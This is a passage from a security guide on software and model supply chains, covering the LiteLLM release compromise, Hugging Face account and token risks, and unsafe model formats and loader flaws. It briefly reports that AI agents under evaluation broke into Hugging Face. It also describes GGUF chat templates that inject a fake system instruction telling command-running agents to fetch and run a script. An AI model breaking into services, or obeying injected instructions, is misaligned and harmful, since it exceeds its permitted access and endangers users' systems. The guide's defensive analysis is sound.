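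The stricter rule would have stopped someone with only the two engineers' tokens, but it might not have protected LiteLLM. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the rule. To withstand a stolen owner's token, an approval has to depend on something outside GitHub. For example, users could require a second signature made with a hardware key that a person has to touch.

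The official pipeline then built the attacker's code, signed it and published it as version 1.107.0. It reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October, and container images followed seven minutes later. As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. It stole credentials, including any keys to hosted models stored in a LiteLLM server's database. On Linux and macOS, it also installed a backdoor.

LiteLLM's team learned of the attack shortly before 13:00 UTC. PyPI stopped offering the release at 13:23, after it had been available for 1 hour 43 minutes. The images on Docker Hub remained available until 14:20 because it was early morning in California and the team had to wake the people with access.

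Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Park points out that the count includes mirrors and build systems, so the number of infected machines is unknown. The count works out to roughly 480 downloads a minute, compared with 780 in March. More teams may have pinned their versions since March, but the time of day and the method of counting could also explain the difference.

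Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Martin reports that Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models on stolen accounts and the victims get the bill. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by the release.

### What users could have checked

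A user who verified the signature on the October image would have found it valid. Trusted publishing also worked as designed, because PyPI received the upload from the workflow that LiteLLM had registered. LiteLLM had planned to add build attestations after the March attack, but an attestation would have helped only if it recorded the malicious repository from which the pipeline fetched its code. One that identified only the release repository would have looked normal.

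Comparing the release with the public source would have exposed the attack. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes how SafeDep did this on the day. The company hashed every file in the release's source distribution and looked for the same hashes in LiteLLM's public repository. The release didn't match the commit that carried its version label but, apart from five edited files, matched one made about two hours later.

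Four of those edits were harmless and also appeared in legitimate LiteLLM releases. The fifth added one line to a settings file, making the build tool include an extra folder. The source distribution left that folder out, so the line was the only visible trace there. The installable wheels, however, contained three files that appeared nowhere in the public source.

A strict comparison would therefore have flagged LiteLLM's good releases as well, and people soon learn to ignore warnings that appear every time. For this check to work routinely, a project has to make its releases match its source exactly or publish a list of the expected differences. The check also has to cover the wheels, because most people install those.

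The precautions from the previous section don't require a team to judge the release. A lock file with hashes would have kept out version 1.107.0 unless somebody updated the file during the attack, and a three-day wait would easily have outlasted the attack. For container images, a team can pin the digest, which is the image's hash. The label "latest" moves to each new release, so teams that used it received the malicious image if they downloaded it during the hours of the attack.

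LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. According to its guide, users should trust a signature from the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0. On 15 November, the project replaced its stored key with short-lived Sigstore certificates tied to its release workflow. This removes a key that someone could steal, and Sigstore's public log makes unexpected signatures easier to spot. The change would not have stopped the October attack, because an attacker who controls the release workflow can still obtain a valid certificate.

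### Signing models

The shop's team also downloads a model, and the hash the team recorded when testing the file doesn't show who published it. To find out whether Alibaba did, the team mostly has to rely on the Hugging Face account's name and security.

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that this exposes users to several risks. An attacker could replace a model with malware, and a publisher could train one with a vulnerable framework or on poisoned or restricted data. They propose that publishers sign their models through Sigstore and use the same kind of public record to prove facts about their training data.

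The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that also supports Sigstore, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. A model usually consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one and signs a list of their names and hashes. To verify the model, a user's computer hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. The signature can therefore cover the weights as well as the tokenizer and settings files, which an attacker can alter to change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. Publishers can sign with a Sigstore identity, their own key or a company certificate.

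Signing protects against a replaced model much better than against the risks from training. A publisher can sign a statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset, but outsiders can't practically confirm this by repeating the training. Training a large model can cost millions of dollars. Even with the same data and settings, a second run usually gives slightly different weights, because parallel processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. Reproducible builds, the only check in the table that catches tampering on a build machine, are therefore largely unavailable for large models.

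Few publishers had adopted model signing by the start of 2026. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025, and IBM signed its Granite 4.0 models that October. Hugging Face let publishers sign individual commits to a model's repository but did not require it. Most popular open models, including Qwen, had no publisher's signature on the finished files, so a team that accepted only signed models would have had few to choose from.

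A publisher's signature on a model doesn't cover modified versions. Many users download versions that volunteers have compressed to run on ordinary computers, or that someone has trained further for a particular task. These versions have different weights, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever made the modified version can sign it, but that signature only identifies the maker, and users still have to trust someone they don't know.

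## Choosing a model repository on a public hub

Few publishers sign their models, so the shop's team has to judge a model mostly by the repository it comes from. A repository on Hugging Face is a folder that holds the model's weights and other files, with a recorded history of changes. Its name combines the publisher's account name and the model's name, as in Qwen/Qwen3-8B.

| Part | Contents | What happens to it on loading |
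|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers set during training | The library reads them into memory, and some file formats can run code at this point |
| Configuration | The model's design, such as its number of layers and vocabulary size | The library uses it to choose the code that runs the model |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text | The library builds the tokenizer from it |
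| Chat template | A pattern for arranging a conversation as the model expects it | The library fills it in for each request |
| Custom code | Python files for designs that the library doesn't support | It runs if the user permits it |
| Model card | A description, usually with instructions | Nothing, but people copy commands from it |

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, puts these parts together when a program calls its `from_pretrained` function with a repository's name. It first downloads the configuration, which names the model's design. Transformers can use its own code for that design if it has any, but it needs the user's permission to run code that only the repository has. It then downloads the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, it picks safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and their labels, if the repository offers it.

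Most programs identify a model only by its repository name. The library then fetches the newest files on the repository's main branch by default, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. A server that restarts without a saved copy of the model can therefore load different files from the ones the team tested.

### Lookalike accounts and download counts

In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Victims ran the script themselves,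 so no setting in a loading library could have protected them.

The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated. Some of the same accounts followed another user, who had published six repositories with a nearly identical script, including two with names beginning with "Qwen".

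Download counts are easy to inflate. The hub's server counts requests for certain files, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, and the company's *Hub documentation* notes that the figures include repeat downloads by the same user. Even a request for a file's metadata counts, according to a thread on the company's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. One test pipeline that starts from scratch a hundred times a day can add a hundred downloads.

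A verified badge is better evidence of identity, because to get one an organisation has to show that it controls a web domain. But *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found so few verified organisations that users could not tell which unverified ones were genuine. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes organisation accounts on the hub whose names resembled or exactly matched those of known companies. The safest way to find Alibaba's account is to follow the link from Alibaba's own website or code repository.

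### Account names that change hands

Even the correct name can lead to the wrong model. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name and upload new models under the old model names.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry in *Model Namespace Reuse*. Both cloud services offered Hugging Face models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing a software backdoor and deployed it. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model, and they removed the backdoor afterwards.

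After a deletion, programs that use the model usually fail, so somebody notices. A transfer is harder to spot. If a company moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names and every program keeps working. If the company then deletes the old account, a stranger can register its name and upload a model under the old model's name. That model replaces the redirect, and programs that still use the old name keep working but load the stranger's files.

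Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google began daily checks for abandoned models after they reported the problem in February 2025, but the names were still reusable when they published that September. A team can check for a redirect by opening the repository's page. If the browser ends up at a different account, the team should confirm that the move was genuine and put the new name in its code.

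Names also caused trouble on Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts small web applications that let people try a model. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu et al., 2026) found that the hub built each app's web address by joining the account name and the app name with a hyphen, although account names can contain hyphens too. Two owners' apps could therefore map to the same address, and an attacker could take over an address whose content other websites still displayed. The researchers scanned 972,546 apps on three hubs and detected 27 with backdoors, some more than a year old. Some had spread because users cloned the apps, so a team should read an app's code before copying it.

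### Stolen access tokens

An attacker who has a publisher's access token with write permission can change the files in the genuine repository, so they don't need an account with a similar name. The publisher's account name and badge stay the same.

Such tokens leak often. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at the security company Lasso found 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens in late 2023 that gave access to 723 organisations' accounts. GitGuardian, which searches for exposed keys, counted more than 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys on public GitHub in 2025, though some of those keys may no longer have worked.

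Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports that Truffle Security found 787 working Hugging Face tokens in the hub's public datasets, including 237 with write access and 70 that could administer an organisation. Most had leaked elsewhere and ended up in a dataset when someone collected text from the web. Hugging Face automatically revokes a token that appears in a public repository if the token belongs to an organisation on its Enterprise plan. Otherwise, Hugging Face emails the person who uploaded the token, and many people don't act on the email.

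AI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company advised users to replace their tokens as a precaution. The shop's server only downloads models, so its token should be read-only.

### What pinning a revision covers

To pin a model, the team sets `revision` to the full hash of a commit it has examined. If an attacker with a stolen token later adds malicious files, the server still fetches the files the team examined. If a stranger registers a deleted account name, the new repository won't contain the pinned commit, and the download fails. Branch and tag names don't protect the team in this way because they can be pointed at a different commit, as happened when attackers redirected version tags in the Trivy attack.

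Like a lock file, a pinned commit doesn't protect a team that chose a malicious copy. It covers only the files in its own repository. The script in Open-OSS/privacy-filter fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository. Custom code can be in a different repository from the weights, and Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, to pin it. A pinned model also becomes unavailable if its publisher deletes it. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that teams keep a checked copy in their own storage, so that they no longer depend on the publisher or on the hub's names.

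### Custom code that runs on loading

A new model design often needs code that the loading library doesn't have yet. The publisher puts this code in the repository, and the user lets the library run it by setting `trust_remote_code` to true. The code then has the same access to files, keys and the network as any other program the user runs.

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched five hubs for code that can run when a model is loaded. They selected repositories that had a custom-code tag or contained Python files with names that loading libraries look for, and included every repository on OpenMMLab, a small hub. They then traced which files could run during loading, which narrowed the set from 128,487 Python files to 67,009.

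They examined the remaining files with static analysers, tools that search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Bandit looks for risky Python calls, Semgrep compares code with a large set of patterns, and CodeQL also traces how data moves through a program. The last three columns show, for each tool, the share of repositories with custom code in which it found something.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
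|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% | None |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% | None |

Custom code is rare on Hugging Face as a whole, but 64% of the repositories that had it were for generating text, which is what the shop needs. The selection may include models that load without their custom code, since a file's name doesn't prove that the model needs the file.

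Most of the tools' findings were not dangerous. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were assert statements, which are checks that stop a program when something unexpected happens. The Semgrep rule with the most hits (42%) warns against mixing the libraries NumPy and PyTorch, which mainly affects speed and compatibility. More than 98% of CodeQL's alerts were for timing attacks, in which someone works out a secret from how long a program takes to compare it. CodeQL probably misidentified a tokenizer's tokens as secret access tokens.

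Unsafe deserialization and commands that run text as code made up about 85% of the weaknesses that Semgrep classified on Hugging Face. Bandit flagged 3,803 downloads from the hub as unsafe because the code fetched files without pinning their version. A team that pins a repository containing such code still gets the newest version of the files the code downloads.

Siddiq and colleagues also ran YARA, which identifies known malware and other files by their contents. It found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics format, and the other common matches only indicated virtual machines.

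The tools can also miss real attacks. Tracing may miss code that a program selects or creates while it runs, and no scan of a repository can examine a file that the code downloads later. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how many repositories are malicious, and are more useful as a guide to how much code a person would have to review.

The hubs leave most of that review to users. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five with documented automatic scanning of uploads, while OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand. None of the hubs isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

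Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 developer discussions and found that some people thought `trust_remote_code` only let the library read a model's description, while others confused it with pinning. `trust_remote_code` controls whether the repository's code may run, and a separate setting, `revision`, controls which version the library fetches. A team that needs a model's custom code should therefore pin the commit before it reads the code. Teams can often avoid custom code, because newer versions of Transformers add built-in support for popular model designs.

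### Harmful configuration files

A configuration file can still be dangerous when the user refuses custom code. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes configurations that point to a file on the user's machine, a website or another repository. For example, a function in an official library might fetch extra data from whichever repository the configuration names and load it unsafely. The attacker then chooses the file that the trusted library's own code opens.

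Researchers searched the configurations of 150,000 Hugging Face repositories for suspicious words and values. The search flagged 13,091 repositories for references to files, 1,324 for web addresses and 35,761 for references to other repositories. The researchers then examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories by hand and with their own tool, ConfigScan, which uses a language model to analyze each configuration alongside the model card and the relevant library code. Two looked suspicious, and the rest were false alarms.

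Simple rules produce many false alarms because configurations often name another repository for legitimate reasons, such as recording which model someone started from. One of the two suspicious repositories belonged to an account called HuggingWorm, so it may have been a researcher's demonstration. The study gives good evidence that the attack is possible, but two examples are too few to estimate how common it is.

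### How vulnerable models spread

A hub can put a warning on a model's page, but a program that downloads the model by name never displays that page. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced the use of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scanners had flagged. In total, 5,040 public GitHub repositories referred to 3,757 of these models (22.1%). The flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Hugging Face Spaces, and other people had trained 419 new models from 136 of the flagged ones.

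Scanners flagged a sentiment-analysis model with more than 655,000 downloads because its pickle file could run code when loaded. Nguyen and colleagues found the model in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces. Only four of the 24 models derived from it had moved to safetensors.

These numbers measure exposure rather than attacks. The flagged model with the most references was a tiny test model from Hugging Face, and the one with the most derived models was YOLO11, from Ultralytics' own account. A reference in code doesn't prove anyone loaded the model.

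To better reflect actual use, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 non-test Python files. In three of the most common frameworks and two others, they found 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could matter. In 553 of these, the loading method either had no safeguard against the flagged problem or had one that the developer hadn't switched on. That count probably overstates the danger, because it includes programs that didn't explicitly require safetensors, even though Transformers prefers that format when it is available. They found no code that checked a model's hash or origin before loading it.

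Models derived from a flagged model don't always inherit its problems. Of the 419 derived models, 43 were also flagged, although the hub had not scanned most of those derived from the text-judging model. Malicious code in a pickle file runs when someone loads the file to train a new model, but it normally doesn't end up in the file that person saves. A backdoor in the model itself can survive further training, and people also copy configurations and custom code from one repository to the next. Checking a derived model therefore includes checking its base model. The derived model's page usually names the base model, but the publisher supplies that information and can leave it out.

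### A checklist for accepting a repository

1. Follow a link from the publisher's own website to its hub account, and copy the repository's full name from there.
2. Open the repository's page. If it redirects to another account, confirm the move with the publisher and use the new name.
3. Read the list of files and the model card. Reject the repository if the card tells users to run a script that the model shouldn't need.
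4. Choose a commit and record its full hash. Download the files at that commit to an isolated machine without loading them, and record their hashes.
5. Read the configuration and look up any web address, file path or other repository it names. For a modified model, compare it with the original publisher's configuration.
6. Check the hub's warnings for the model and its base model, then scan the downloaded files.
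7. Load the model on the isolated machine with `trust_remote_code` off. If that fails, try a newer version of the library.
8. If the model still needs custom code, read all of it, including anything it imports or downloads. Run it only on a machine that has no valuable keys and no internet access.
9. Copy the accepted files to the team's own storage and make the server load them from there. Search the team's code, including default settings and examples, for places that still fetch the model by name.
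10. Treat every update as a new repository. Compare its files with the accepted ones and repeat the checks on whatever has changed.

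## Choosing a model file format and loading it safely

A repository often offers the same model in several file formats. The choice affects security because some formats hold only data, while others hold instructions that the loading program carries out. Deserialization turns a stored file back into objects in a program's memory, and an attacker who controls the instructions can use this step to run code.

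### How pickle works

Pickle, Python's built-in storage format, can save almost any Python object, so researchers can use it to keep a half-trained model together with its settings and training progress. PyTorch adopted pickle early, so files ending in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin` usually contain pickled data, often inside a ZIP archive.

A pickle file is a program for a stack machine, a simple interpreter that keeps its working values in a pile. Each instruction adds a value to the top of the pile, takes values off or changes them. Most instructions do ordinary things such as creating a number or a list, but some import a function from any Python library installed on the computer, and others call it. Pickle needs to import and call functions because rebuilding a complicated object often means calling a function from the library that defines it.

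A harmless pickle that measures the length of a word takes five steps, leaving out some bookkeeping:

1. Import Python's `len` function, which measures length, and put it on the stack.
2. Put the text "weights" on the stack.
3. Wrap the text in a tuple, the form in which pickle passes values to a function.
4. Take the function and the tuple off the stack, call the function, and put the result on the stack.
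5. Stop, and return the value on top of the stack to the program that opened the file.

The program receives the number 7, which appears nowhere in the file. If an attacker replaces `len` with a function that runs operating-system commands and replaces the word with a command, the same five steps run that command.

The call happens in step 4, but the program has nothing to inspect until step 5, so it is too late to check that a file contains a genuine model after loading it. The check may even pass, because a pickle can run a command and then build a working model. Some security tools have the same problem. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves ModelTracer out of its comparison of scanners because ModelTracer loads a suspect file before analysing what the file did. Python's `pickletools` module is safer because it lists a pickle's instructions without running them.

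### How common pickle still is

Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. Yet *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. By then, repositories containing pickles had 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two years earlier, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). These totals overstate the exposure, because about 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many users may never have opened the pickle.

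Pickle is much rarer in new repositories. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. Only 929 of them (9.3%) contained pickle-based models, though their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. This suggests that most publishers of popular new models have moved to other formats. The 9.3% isn't directly comparable with the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found, because they counted repositories of every age and old models stay online.

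A model with safe weights can still include a pickle file. Alibaba publishes Qwen3 as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions that included a pickle file of training settings. A server that only answers questions does not need those settings, so the shop's team can delete the file from its copy.

### Comparing the formats

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) argues that dividing formats into safe ones that hold data and dangerous ones that hold code is misleading, because a data file can contain the names of functions that the loader then looks up and calls. The paper recommends asking what a format can express and how the loader processes it.

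| Format | What a file can hold | What else the model needs | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python object, with calls to any installed function | The library that defines the model | Runs an attacker's code by design |
| Pickle in PyTorch's weights-only mode | Arrays of numbers, simple values and calls to a few permitted functions | Code for the model's design | Two serious flaws, and it refuses some harmless models |
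| Safetensors | Named arrays of numbers and short text notes | Code for the design, a configuration and usually a tokenizer | No known way to run code |
| GGUF | Arrays, settings, a tokenizer and a chat template | A program that supports the design, such as llama.cpp | Malicious templates, and malware stored after the weights |
| ONNX | Arrays and a graph of predefined operations | A program that runs ONNX, sometimes with extra operations | Some operations are open to abuse in certain settings |
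| TensorFlow SavedModel | Arrays and a graph of TensorFlow operations | TensorFlow | Operations that access files or the network |
| Keras | Arrays and a description of layers, which may include Python code | Keras, and code for any custom layers | Several ways around its safe mode |
| Skops | A description of a scikit-learn model and its Python types | scikit-learn, and a person to approve unfamiliar types | Checks on the wrong field, and a fallback to pickle |

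### Safetensors and GGUF

A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each array's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the numbers, which the loader copies into memory without calling any function specified in the file. Hugging Face released the format in 2022, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported a favourable security audit. *CryptoTensors* (2025) reports that many leading language models now use the format by default.

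A safetensors file stores a model's weights but not the code that runs the model, so the code must come from elsewhere. Qwen's code comes from the Transformers library, but the code for an unusual design may come from the model's own repository, and it can do as much harm as a pickle file. Digregorio and colleagues therefore say that weights-only formats move the problem of trust rather than solve it.

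Safetensors is also faster for a server. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compared the two formats on 11 models, and safetensors files loaded 1.24 to 1.87 times as fast as pickles. Pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times as fast at saving files of about a gigabyte or more, a difference of almost eight seconds on the largest model. A team that saves its own model every few minutes during training may have a reason to use pickle for those files, but it can still publish the finished model as safetensors.

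GGUF is popular for running language models on ordinary computers. It puts the weights in one file with the settings, the tokenizer and the chat template, which is a small program. Programs such as llama.cpp run the template in a restricted environment where it cannot reach the operating system, but it can still add text to the prompt without the user seeing it.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two campaigns that misused the chat templates in GGUF model files. In the first, when a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script, aimed at any agent that could run commands. In the second, the attacker appended a Windows remote-control program after the last array of weights, in a part of the file that loaders don't read. The attacker later changed the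 template so that the model would begin each answer with a command for the user to run, which would extract the hidden program and start it.

Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five such models, with 2,428 downloads in total. This doesn't establish the "2400+ victims" in the title, because one person can download a file several times and nobody knows how many people ran the command. The attacks do show that a model file can cause harm even if loading it runs no code.

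The team can defend against both parts of the second attack. Reading the chat template would reveal the added instruction, and pinning an earlier commit would have kept the attacker's new template out. To find an appended program, the team can compare the file's size with the end position of the last array, which is recorded in the header. The safetensors loader makes this check itself and rejects a file with extra bytes. But models in safetensors format also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, and the team should read those too.

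### TensorFlow SavedModel and ONNX

A TensorFlow SavedModel contains a graph, a network of operations that turns the input into a prediction. TensorFlow can run this graph without the Python code that created it. Most of the operations do arithmetic, but others read data from files, write output or send information over the network. Developers need these operations to prepare data and find errors, but an attacker can also put them in a graph, so TensorFlow's security documentation warns that models are programs.

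Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, used an AI agent to search the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 for operations that TensorFlow saves with a model and that can access files or the network, especially ones whose main purpose is something else. After checking the agent's results by hand, they wrote two demonstration attacks around a model that multiplies its input by a stored number. One reads a private file and sends it to an attacker's server. The other downloads a malicious script and arranges for the user's command shell to run it later.

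Malicious operations in a SavedModel run when someone requests a prediction, not when the file loads. A SavedModel that loads without incident on a test machine may therefore still run them on the first server that uses it for predictions.

The two published examples may not work on another machine exactly as printed. Both pass data through an ordinary Python function, and according to TensorFlow's documentation, a saved model does not include that function's body. The underlying risk does not depend on these examples, however, because Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues that also used TensorFlow operations for file access and network messages.

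ONNX, a format that many frameworks can read, also stores a graph, but builds it from a limited set of mathematical operations. The documentation of scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning, calls ONNX the most secure way to save its models. Kellas and colleagues note that some ONNX operations could be abused in certain settings, though they knew of no real attacks. Because ONNX's operations are limited, many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to it, and it suits prediction better than further training. Some ONNX models also need an extra library of operations, which the team has to check like any other code.

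### Flaws in PyTorch's weights-only mode

PyTorch's `torch.load` function can open a pickle in weights-only mode, which has been the default since version 2.6. In this mode, the function still follows the pickle's instructions but lets them import only names on a short allowlist, enough to rebuild arrays and simple values. The five-step example fails at step 1 because `len` is not on the list.

In April 2025, a researcher reported that a malicious file could run code even with weights-only mode on. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), PyTorch still accepted an old format based on tar archives, and its code for reading that format had no restricted mode, so `torch.load` loaded such files unsafely. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) lists versions up to 2.5.1 as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. From version 2.6.0, PyTorch rejects the old format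 when weights-only mode is on.

This flaw also undid a fix in vLLM, the shop's model server. Malicious model files could run code in vLLM, so its developers had switched on weights-only mode. According to Corgea's notice on CVE-2025-24357, the fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. A team that installed the corrected vLLM with an older PyTorch could still have been vulnerable.

A second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026. A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code, according to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026). The attack did not require importing a forbidden function. According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, the loader applied instructions meant for dictionaries to other types of objects and did not check an array's declared size against the amount of data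 in the file.

PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0, but copies packaged by an operating system may still be vulnerable. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. A team that installs PyTorch through its operating system should also check that system's security notices.

The team can also use the harmless five-step example to test the restriction, by saving it in PyTorch's current format and opening it the way the server opens models. If the result is 7, the restriction is off. If PyTorch blocks the file, the restriction works for that format, but not necessarily for others. A team running PyTorch 2.5.1 could have passed this test and still been exposed through the tar format.

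### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, replace pickle with a description of the model in JSON, a plain-text data format. The description contains the names of Python classes and functions, which the loader looks up to build the objects. Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of both loaders and found six vulnerabilities, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code.

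Keras has a safe mode setting that blocks code hidden in Lambda layers, which can contain any Python function. The first vulnerability, CVE-2025-1550, bypassed safe mode without using a Lambda layer. A model file could name a function from any Python module as if it were a layer, and Keras checked little more than whether the function existed. Version 3.9 limited imports to a list of trusted modules, most of them Keras's own.

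The researchers then found that Keras's own modules were enough for an attack. A file could call an internal function that turned off safe mode during loading, then call others to run code. This vulnerability received two identifiers, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906. The developers responded by accepting only object types that Keras is meant to save and by putting several internal functions on a denylist.

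In the third Keras vulnerability, CVE-2025-9905, the safe mode flag had no effect on files in HDF5, an older format that Keras still opens. Keras accepted the flag but never passed it to the HDF5 loader, and it gave no warning. An attacker needed only an ordinary Lambda layer containing malicious code. As with PyTorch's tar flaw, the developers had protected the new format but not the old one. Keras 3.11.3 fixes this by passing the flag to the loader.

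Two vulnerabilities in Skops came from checking one field and using another. Skops shows the user any types in a file that it does not already trust, and loads the model only after the user approves them. In CVE-2025-54412, Skops checked a name made up of a module and a function, but when it fetched the function, it ignored the module field and always looked in Python's `operator` module. An attacker could write a harmless-looking module name in the file, and the user would approve something different from what ran.

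In CVE-2025-54413, skops checked the two fields that named an object's module and class, but not the third, which determined which part of the object it fetched. An attacker could use a file to move from one object to the next until it reached the Python functions that run text as code. Version 0.12.0 fixed both vulnerabilities by requiring the checked names to match what the loader uses and by showing the user the contents of the third field.

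The last vulnerability, CVE-2025-54886, was a fallback to an unsafe loader. Skops has a tool for writing model cards, which opens the model to describe it. Skops files are ZIP archives, and if the tool received anything else, it silently switched to joblib, which loads pickles. An attacker could therefore rename a pickle to look like a Skops file, and the tool would load it. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to permit this fallback explicitly.

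All six are logical flaws as well as vulnerabilities. A reviewer can look for similar mistakes in any loader by following each value from the line that checks it to the line that uses it. The reviewer can also try every file type the loader accepts, with the safety setting on, and confirm that an unexpected file produces an error.

### Whether a safe mode is a security boundary

Google's security team, which handles vulnerability reports for Keras, declined to fix the HDF5 flaw. It told Digregorio and colleagues that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier that its maker commits to defending, so any way through it counts as a vulnerability. The team argued that a safe mode is not really possible in Python, because models are code.

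The team added that it did not speak for Keras's developers, who later accepted the report and fixed the flaw. The fix helps users, but Google's view is the better basis for planning. The researchers had already used Keras's own functions to defeat one round of fixes, and *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) mentions the large number of Keras CVEs published in 2025.

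Many users also run old versions. Digregorio and colleagues counted PyPI downloads in the three weeks after Keras 3.9.0 came out with its security fix in March 2025. Version 3.9.0 was downloaded most, but the next two versions were from 2023 and had about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Some of those downloads probably came from automated systems with pinned versions, which don't get security fixes until somebody updates the lock file.

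The names of these settings may make users too confident. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the study was about security. Participants saw short programs that differed in only one setting, rated how comfortable they would be running each, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

| Setting | Average comfort, out of 10 | Worried that the model could run code |
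|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 83% |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 15% |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 53% |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 25% |

Some of this drop in worry was reasonable, because both settings block real attacks. But with Keras's safe mode on, only eight people still worried about code execution, and half of those were security specialists. With protection turned off, both programs could run an attacker's code, yet far more people worried about the Keras one. One likely reason is that `safe_mode=False` sounds like a warning, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about what to load. The survey did not test the names separately, and its participants were a small group recruited through social media and direct contact, so the results don't establish how common these beliefs are.

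### Models that weights-only mode refuses

Weights-only mode also refuses some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues listed the functions and classes used by model files in the most popular repositories that offered only pickles. In 219 of 1,426 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class that the default allowlist did not permit. Those 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month.

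When weights-only mode rejects a library's models, the library's developers can turn the mode off in their own code, leaving users less safe than they realise. Flair, a library for analysing text, produces such models, and its developers disabled the mode inside their loading function. Anyone who calls that function gets unrestricted pickle loading without choosing it. The shop's team can find such cases by searching its libraries' source code for `weights_only=False`.

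Kellas and colleagues built a tool, PickleBall, that gives each library its own allowlist. It works from the library's source code, which it assumes is trustworthy, and never needs to see the program that created the model. The analysis begins with the class of object that the library's loading function is supposed to return, and then follows these rules:

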